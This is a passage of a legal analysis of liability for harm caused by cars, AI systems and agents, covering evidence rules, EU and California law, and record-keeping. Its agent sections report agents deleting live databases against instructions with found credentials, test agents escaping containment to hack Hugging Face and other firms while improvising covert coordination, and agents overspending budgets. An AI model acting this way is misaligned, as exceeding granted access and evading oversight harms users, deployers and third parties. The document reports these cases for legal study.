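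In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic data that a party had a duty to keep because it was involved in a lawsuit or should have anticipated one. The rule applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data and the data cannot be restored or replaced. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable to the party only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. If the loss was merely careless but harmed the opponent's case, the judge may only repair the harm, for example by letting both sides tell the jury about the loss.

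If the highway patrol had scrapped the computers and Tesla's copy had never turned up, these conditions would have barred the Key Largo plaintiffs from getting an adverse inference about the most important file in the case, because Judge Bloom found only negligence. The rule also covers only data that once existed, so a firm that never recorded what its system detected faces no penalty under it.

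Deliberate destruction has much harsher consequences. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued its rival AllRide. The night before a hearing, AllRide disclosed that it had left an automatic deletion setting running on its email server, which had destroyed the whole company's emails from before mid-March 2019. In *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), Judge Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted WeRide's request for sanctions, striking out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entering default against all three.

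Tesla has fared worse in a Florida state case unrelated to Autopilot. Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala died in Coral Gables in 2021 when a Model 3 went over a hump at high speed, hit trees and caught fire. Their families say the battery and underbody were unsafe. Tesla's lawyers said they had already handed over the relevant test reports, but the company later produced 8,100 pages and then another 123,000. Some reports described a test in which the underside of a car slammed into the ground after a rise in the road, much like the one in the crash. A test that closely resembles the accident is very strong evidence that the company foresaw the risk.

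CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Judge Michael Robinson's finding that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of his orders. He made Tesla pay the families' costs and warned that he might instruct the jury to draw an adverse inference. Alcala's family later asked for sanctions that would end the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a blog post very hostile to Tesla, reports that in August 2026 a special magistrate recommended the adverse instruction but left Tesla's defences in place. Tesla's lawyer denied withholding anything intentionally and blamed copying errors and misunderstandings. The trial was due to start on 30 November.

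### Later fixes and the 2023 recall

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars parties in American federal trials from using later repairs to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A party can still use them for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the other side disputes that.

Rule 407 is the obvious ground for Tesla's objection to evidence of its 2023 recall. Mary Cummings had said the recall's remedy would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot that day. The rule forbids using the recall this way to prove a defect. The plaintiffs could have answered that some courts do not apply the rule when a regulator forces the change, since excluding the evidence then does nothing to encourage voluntary repairs. Tesla's recall was formally voluntary but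 followed findings by NHTSA, so either side could have argued the point. Judge Bloom avoided the question by finding enough other evidence for punitive damages.

The recall was weak evidence for another reason besides its date. NHTSA counted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, which makes it harder to say that the same remedy would have saved anyone in Key Largo.

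Rule 407 restricts what a jury may consider, but a judge has more freedom when deciding whether to admit an expert's evidence. Judge Bloom could therefore count Tesla's later policy of suspending inattentive drivers against the company when she admitted Moore's opinion. At trial, the plaintiffs could have used that policy to contradict a Tesla witness who said suspensions were pointless.

### Complexity does not excuse the plaintiff

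The Key Largo plaintiffs had no evidence of a manufacturing defect and asked Judge Bloom to leave that claim open because the technology was so new. She called the argument "specious" and held that they still bore the burden of proof even though the technology was complex and cutting-edge.

The ruling is sound, since a plaintiff can look for this kind of defect even in AI. An expert could compare the software in the car with the version Tesla released, or check for a failed update or a badly calibrated camera.

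The design claim survived although the experts couldn't fully explain the failure either. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own, because the systems depended on one another in a way the plaintiffs considered opaque. But a jury can decide, without knowing which component was responsible, that a car is less safe than consumers expect if it detects an obstacle and gives no warning.

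Florida also has a limited presumption for products that fail. In *Cassisi v. Maytag* (1981), a case about a clothes dryer fire, an appeals court held that a malfunction during normal use lets a jury infer that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court has upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. This inference would probably not have saved the claim against Tesla, which said its software had worked as designed.

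### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone much further with Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. Member states must put it into national law by that date, and claimants will sue under the national statutes. If a country is late, claimants cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

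European product liability is strict and covers software, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning after it is sold, and any recall. A European court could therefore weigh a recall that Rule 407 would keep from an American jury deciding the same issue.

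A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That may matter as much as the presumptions, because many European countries have had nothing like American discovery. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the presumptions, which the defendant can rebut, help with the defect and the link.

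| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply to a crash like Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence when ordered | Defect | A maker that wrongly said it had no snapshot could face it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | Useful only if a rule covered driver monitoring or location limits |
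| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Disputed if the maker says that the software worked as designed |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Strong if the defect is a failure to keep drivers attentive |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Helps if experts cannot tell which system failed |

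The European presumption about disclosure does not depend on bad faith. Judge Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as defective, since Tesla had only been careless, but in Europe a careless failure to disclose might be enough. The presumption would also be milder than the sanction the Key Largo plaintiffs wanted, which would have left Tesla unable to contest the defect at all. A court might see no reason to apply the presumption once the evidence had turned up.

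The last presumption in the table is for complex cases. In the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, legislators used AI as an example and said that claimants should not have to explain how a system's characteristics make proof difficult. But claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The Key Largo plaintiffs would probably have lost their manufacturing claim in Europe too, because they had no evidence of a manufacturing defect.

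None of these presumptions requires a court to assume that the manufacturer foresaw anything. Foreseeability matters in the state-of-the-art defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In a 1997 case on the older directive, the EU Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice.

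In negligence, a claimant must show that a careful firm would have known of the danger, whereas under the directive the manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect. The relevant period runs for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control, so a firm that keeps updating its software cannot rely only on what people knew on the day of sale. It also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later, if its own update, or its failure to supply one needed for safety, caused the defect. Member states may, within limits, remove the state-of-the-art defence.

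The parties can still argue over how to describe the defect. The developer of the hospital's scheduling agent would say that nobody could have discovered how it would react to one laboratory's new data format, while the family would say that everyone knew such agents sometimes rank urgent patients too low. If a court accepted the family's description, the defence would fail even if nobody knew how to fix the problem, because the defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered.

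The directive does not cover many of the losses in earlier cases. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Jake Moffatt's airfare, Mark Walters's reputation and Quoine's bitcoin would fall outside it. Most claims against deployers would too, unless they had substantially modified the product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025, so those claimants still depend on ordinary national law.

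### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill does not change the burden of proof and expressly preserves other defences. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Under California's bill, Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would now fail outright, though it would probably have failed there before. The bill may be most useful in cases about AI agents, where a defendant might argue that the agent's own decision was an intervening cause that ends the defendant's liability. The defendant can no longer win just because the agent made the decision, but it can win by showing that a decision of that kind was unforeseeable. The plaintiff must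 still prove duty, breach and causation.

The two arguments will be hard to separate in practice, since the same engineer could testify for either. In the hospital case, the developer could not tell a California jury that the agent demoted the patient by itself, but it could say that none of its tests had produced such an error, that the laboratory had changed its format without warning, and that the hospital had removed the doctor who used to check the list.

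## Applying the tests to AI agents: what to record and who answers

The hospital's developer could describe its tests to a jury, but probably could not say why the agent moved that patient on that night. In *Quoine*, Maxime Boonen could explain why he had typed the number 10. An AI agent receives a goal and picks its own steps, so there may be nobody who can explain a particular step. Often the developer can offer only a rate, such as how frequently the agent broke a rule in testing.

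Knowledge about an agent is also divided, as it was between the hospital, its developer and the nurse. The deployer may be the only one who knows which files, accounts and money the agent can access. Each party can truthfully say that someone else had the information that would have made the harm foreseeable.

Courts have had little chance to decide who is responsible for what AI agents do. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes a federal appeals court as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on the question. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law*, by a New York litigator, also calls the case law sparse, but says courts have so far consistently looked to the deployer. Because this pattern rests on a few early decisions, it is a tendency at most.

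### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business for software founders, although SaaStr's founder had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

Nine months later, a similar thing happened at PocketOS, a small software firm. According to Wilk Auslander, its coding agent ran into a login problem on 24 April 2026, found an access key in a configuration file, and used it to delete the firm's live database and backups in nine seconds. PocketOS recovered the data only because its cloud provider had other backups that the agent had not reached.

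The founder blamed "systemic failures" that had made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable". That is a risky claim for a deployer to make, because if he was right, a careful firm could have foreseen the deletion, and PocketOS was one of the firms in a position to do so. Under *Hughes*, it matters little that nobody would have predicted a login problem ending with an empty database, because the foreseeable danger was that an agent might use whatever access it could find. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach and storing a backup where it could not delete it would both have been cheap.

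Agents have since destroyed other kinds of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes an individual user who lost a year of lecture notes as well. A production company that gives an agent broad access to its server should expect that the agent may damage its work. A professor who asks for new page numbers has much less reason to expect this, and the developer is far better placed to know that such a small task can go so wrong.

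The professor's agent apologised and blamed its "own carelessness". This apparent confession is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible apology for nearly anything when a user is angry, and its explanation may have no connection with what caused the deletion. A court would learn more from the log of the agent's actions and the list of its permissions.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells products to prevent such damage, and some of the cases may be weaker than others. Still, a plaintiff could use the list to argue that by 2026 a careful firm would have checked its agents' permissions. The argument is strongest against a firm like Replit, which had already had such an accident.

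### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known security weaknesses into working attacks. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment, but the agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no tampering with its public models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and a user's account at another service.

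KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, disagreed with news reports that called the agent "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, adding that it had found a way to cheat. The behaviour is easier to foresee on his reading, since developers have more reason to expect an agent to cheat at a test than to turn against them.

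*Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the agents got out through a security flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI's best argument would be the narrow one that it could not have foreseen that route. But isolating the test suggests that it had considered the risk of escape, and anyone who asks agents to practise attacks should expect that they might attack the wrong target if they got out. The isolation also counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows some care. The harder issue for the company is why nobody stopped the agents afterwards. Close monitoring, a check similar to the comparison of orders that Knight Capital lacked, would have caught an escape by any route.

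Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that had improvised a message board and were using it to move through the network. The employees on call decided the test could continue.

This is better evidence of notice than Knight's 97 unread emails, because people at OpenAI read the alert, investigated it and made a decision. The company can argue that the agents were then a problem only on its own network, and that its staff had no reason to consider the risk to outsiders. A court would have to decide whether the agents' going where they should not inside the company gave fair warning that they might do the same outside it. It probably did, because the staff already knew that the agents were not keeping to the task, and pausing a test is usually a small burden.

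The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that its test environment had not been secure. They told the company to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. After that letter, OpenAI could hardly deny that it had a duty to keep them. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August.

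California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, a claim over conduct that harms the community at large. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of "knowingly" testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Knowledge matters because, in an earlier public nuisance case about lead paint, California courts made liability depend on proof that the makers had promoted the paint while knowing of the hazard. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet tested these allegations.

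Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these as escapes from containment. A court would want to know how many came before the July intrusion and how closely they resembled it. Judge Bloom excluded 229 incidents from the Key Largo trial because the plaintiffs had not described them well enough to compare. The day before it announced the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed an incident that may be similar enough to compare. A pre-release model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and OpenAI had paused it (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused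 by one of its models* (2026)).

California also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring it promised in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI answered that the state had singled it out for problems that other major AI companies have also had, and that it had worked hard since the incident to understand and fix them. The comparison with other companies may help OpenAI on breach, since a court will look at what comparable firms do. It does not help on foreseeability, because a major developer should expect a problem that its competitors have also had.

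The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalties depends largely on how a judge counts violations. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000 per defendant, while the 17,600 separate actions that the complaint attributes to the attacking agents would come to $44 million.

### When an agent shops for its user

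The most important American ruling on agents so far concerns who acted, and the judges did not need to consider what anyone foresaw. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this, and that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

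In March 2026 the trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that access without Amazon's permission was unauthorised even if the customer had agreed to it.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon with help from the assistant, which was "a tool, not a person". They also noted that the Act is a criminal statute, so a broad reading might expose ordinary users to prosecution. FindLaw reported that Amazon asked the full court to rehear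 the case. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

Perplexity had about as much notice as a company can get, but that made no difference because liability under the statute depended on who had gained access to Amazon's computers. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. In a negligence claim, the facts about the servers would have a quite different significance. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on instructions from Perplexity. A company that sends an agent its next instruction can also refuse to send it, so the company is an operator along with the user.

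The ruling may also leave users at greater legal risk than they realise. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks what legal claims Amazon might now have against users. A shopper could then be held responsible for steps that Perplexity's servers selected and the shopper never saw.

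### Published test results as notice

Developers often publish rates of bad behaviour in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that comes out with the model. A rate cannot show that an agent will misbehave on a given task, but it can make misbehaviour somewhere close to certain. If an agent does something wrong with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong act in n tasks is

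1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system card reports that an agent used login details nobody had given it in one test task out of 1,000, a deployer that runs 1,000 tasks a year has a 63% chance of seeing this at least once. At 5,000 tasks the chance is over 99%. The developer, whose customers may run a million tasks a day, should expect about 1,000 cases daily.

These figures apply to real work only if it resembles the tests, which it may not. Testers often design tasks to elicit misbehaviour, so the real rate could be far lower. It could also be higher if a deployer gives the agent more access than the testers did. The tests are therefore a better guide to the kind of behaviour to expect than to its frequency.

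Foreseeability depends on the kind of act. Courts and regulators have treated similar information as notice. Judge Bloom thought the safety board's letter to Tesla helped to justify sending punitive damages to a jury, and British regulators held Citigroup's own audits against it. A system card is harder to explain away than either document, because the developer ran the tests, wrote up the results and chose to publish them. If the agent later uses a stray password to get into a customer's accounts, the developer had actual knowledge that its agent did this kind of thing. The developer would then find it very hard to use the exception that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce leaves for unforeseeable kinds of act, and a plaintiff would have little need for Abungu's relaxed test for duty.

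OpenAI's win against Mark Walters shows the limit of this argument, because a plaintiff must still prove that the developer left out a reasonable precaution. That will often be easier to prove with agents than with chatbots. Nobody knows how to stop a chatbot from ever inventing a fact, but a developer can make an agent ask before it uses a password it wasn't given.

A deployer that never opened the system card has no actual knowledge of the rate. It has constructive knowledge if a careful deployer would have read the card, which depends mostly on what the deployer allows the agent to do. A bank that lets an agent move money should read what the developer published about it, but a florist who uses one to draft replies to customers probably doesn't need to.

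How the developer communicates the result also matters. A system card can be very long, and a warning deep inside it may never reach the people who set an agent's permissions. Individual users will rarely have reason to read the card. Judge Bloom thought a jury could blame Tesla for McGee's failure to read a manual that the plaintiffs said was hard to find. A developer that wants to rely on its card as a warning should repeat the important results in the setup instructions.

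Htin proposes that deployers report serious AI failures and near misses to a central database, and that a danger should count as known once it has appeared there often enough. "Ignorance of the database would no longer be a defense," he writes. This would suit dangers that recur across many firms. But somebody would need to sort the reports, or a small firm could be treated as knowing about thousands of failures unrelated to its business.

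### What to record

The earlier cases suggest that a deployer should record the items below about an agent, because a court or regulator has already wanted to know about each one.

| What to record | What a court or regulator wanted to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Did the firm know where the system was unsuitable, and could it have blocked such use? | Tesla's manual and Card Sound Road |
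| Permissions granted, and why | Could the system do more than its job required, and would any limit really have stopped it? | Knight's $2 million limit, which no control enforced |
| Tests run and failures found | Would a careful test have revealed the fault, and did anyone act on the results? | The J-Com cancellation bug and Citigroup's audits |
| Incidents and near misses | Had something similar happened before? | Earlier Autopilot crashes and Knight's test-data error of 2011 |
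| Warnings received, and the response | When did the firm learn of the danger, and what did it do next? | The publishers' complaints to Google in Munich |
| Changes of model, prompt or settings | What changed before the harm, and did anyone test again? | Citigroup's price limit, raised in March 2020 and left there |
| Who could stop the system | Who should have stopped it, and by what time? | The Tokyo exchange's delay in halting trading |

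Entries need dates and names, since many of these disputes depended on what somebody knew on a particular day. A dated note might have settled why B2C2 changed its software on the day Quoine's price program failed.

The entry on changes is especially important because an agent can change without the deployer doing anything. If the developer replaces the model behind an agent, tests run before the replacement are evidence about a different system. A new line in the prompt can matter as much. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, a different instruction was enough to raise prices.

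A deployer should also keep its own copy of the agent's action log. The Key Largo plaintiffs needed a hacker and a computer from police storage to find data that Tesla said it did not have. A deployer whose logs exist only on the developer's servers may have similar trouble getting them once the two are in a dispute.

The scheme largely agrees with official guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. Its four parts (govern, map, measure and manage) cover who is responsible, what the system is for, how the firm tests it, and how the firm handles incidents and switches the system off. But NIST wrote it for AI in general and gives little attention to an agent's permissions. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, concentrates on permissions. It advises firms to limit in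 advance which tools and data an agent can reach, decide which steps need a person's approval, keep monitoring the agent once it is running, and tell users what it can do.

Both frameworks are guides to managing risk, so a firm could follow them and still be unable to show a judge when a particular manager heard about a particular failure. The scheme includes dates and names so that the firm can show this.

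Htin wants courts to go further and treat compliance with a recognised standard such as NIST's as initial evidence of reasonable care. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the law would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had records showing that it followed such a standard. He points out that Texas already protects developers who comply with NIST's framework. The presumption would give firms a good reason to keep records, but a court should look at what the records contain as well as whether they exist. Citigroup had auditors, written findings and a repair programme, but the basket limit was still missing in London.

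### The fear of writing it down

Lawyers sometimes advise clients to put as little as possible in writing, because an opponent may use written records against them, as the Key Largo plaintiffs used Tesla's manual and California is using OpenAI's framework. If a firm writes "the agent sometimes exceeds its budget", a plaintiff can use that as evidence that the firm foresaw the overspending.

In ordinary compensation claims, a firm gains very little by not testing or keeping records. Constructive knowledge is usually enough for liability, so a firm that runs no tests is in much the same position as one that tests and ignores the results. It also has no evidence of care to offer. OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI partly on unchallenged evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, and a firm cannot create such evidence after the event. The developer's system card, the cloud provider's logs and employees'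 messages will exist even if the firm keeps no records of its own.

But the reply from constructive knowledge has limits, and firms have reason to worry. Punitive damages, which made up most of the Key Largo award, usually require something close to actual knowledge. Frank calculations can be especially dangerous. In 1999 a California jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after the plaintiffs produced an internal memo that put a dollar value on deaths in fuel fires, roughly as the Hand formula requires. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

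The objection is correct in a narrow range of cases, where a record does create liability. Suppose an agent does something so strange that no careful firm would have thought to test for it, but one engineer sees it happen once and writes it down. The harm would have been unforeseeable without the note, but the note gave the firm notice. This is also the case where the note was most likely to prevent the harm.

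A firm protects itself best by recording its response next to each risk. A note that "the agent sometimes exceeds its budget" is damaging by itself, but much less so if the next line says that the firm set a hard spending limit the same day. If the firm decides to do nothing, it should write down why, including the burden the precaution would have put on its customers as well as itself. If it can't give a reason for accepting the danger, it should probably fix it. Legal advice to the firm is usually confidential, but the facts behind it are not, so copying a lawyer into every email will not keep a failed test confidential.

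### A ruinous order under three records

Suppose a bakery owner (the user) uses an online purchasing service (the deployer), which runs an agent built by an AI company (the developer). The owner types an instruction to keep the bakery in flour until the end of December at the lowest price per kilo, within the usual budget. That budget is £600 a month. The agent finds a bulk discount and orders £60,000 of flour. The supplier refuses to take it back, and the bakery closes.

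In this example, the supplier did not suspect a mistake, so the order stands. In all three versions, the developer's tests had shown that when a seller offered a bulk discount, the agent exceeded its budget in one order out of 200.

| Record | Who should bear most of the loss |
|---|---|
| The developer reported the result to its customers and advised a hard spending limit. The service set one at £2,000, then removed it in October after complaints about blocked orders. Nobody noted a reason or tested again. | The service |
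| The developer kept the result to itself and told customers that the agent stays within budget. The service ran 500 trial orders without a problem, but none included a bulk discount. | The developer |
| The limit was in place. The agent stopped and asked the owner to approve a £60,000 order, marked as non-refundable and 100 times the usual amount. The owner approved it. | The bakery owner |

With the first record, the service had actual notice and a remedy it had already used, like Citigroup with its basket limit in New York. The developer did what a careful developer should. The service could argue that its customers wanted the limit removed. The limit did inconvenience them, but a higher limit or an extra confirmation would have met most of their complaints.

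The second record reverses this, because the service had no particular reason to suspect the developer's assurance and its own trials supported it. The service still should not escape blame entirely. A hard limit costs almost nothing, and any firm that lets software spend other people's money should expect that it may spend too much. A court that described the danger that broadly would give the service a share of the blame, though smaller than the developer's.

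The outcome for the third record depends on what the owner saw. If the screen showed one order and one large number, approving it was careless. If the £60,000 order was near the bottom of a list of 30 routine purchases, all approved with a single button, the service had built something like Citigroup's pop-up box, with its 711 warnings. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit during a simulated fire, although the robot had already malfunctioned. A service should therefore expect some customers to approve whatever the agent suggests. Htin favours steps that deliberately slow people down, and here the service could make the owner type the amount before a very large order goes through.

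Even if the bakery could show that its loss was foreseeable, English and American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, particularly between parties with no contract. The owner may therefore have a good contract claim against the service but no claim against the developer, even with the second record. The EU's new product rules would not help, because they exclude business losses. In California, neither company could defend itself by saying that the agent had made the decision on its own, but that rule would not create a new claim for the owner.

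The service would then have to recover the money from the developer under their contract. According to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, contracts are likely to remain the main way businesses divide such losses. The developer may have capped its liability at a year's fees, which could be far less than £60,000. The false assurance about budgets would then be the service's most valuable evidence, because courts are often less willing to enforce a cap in favour of a party that knew its statement was untrue. The service would need the developer's test records to prove that the developer knew.
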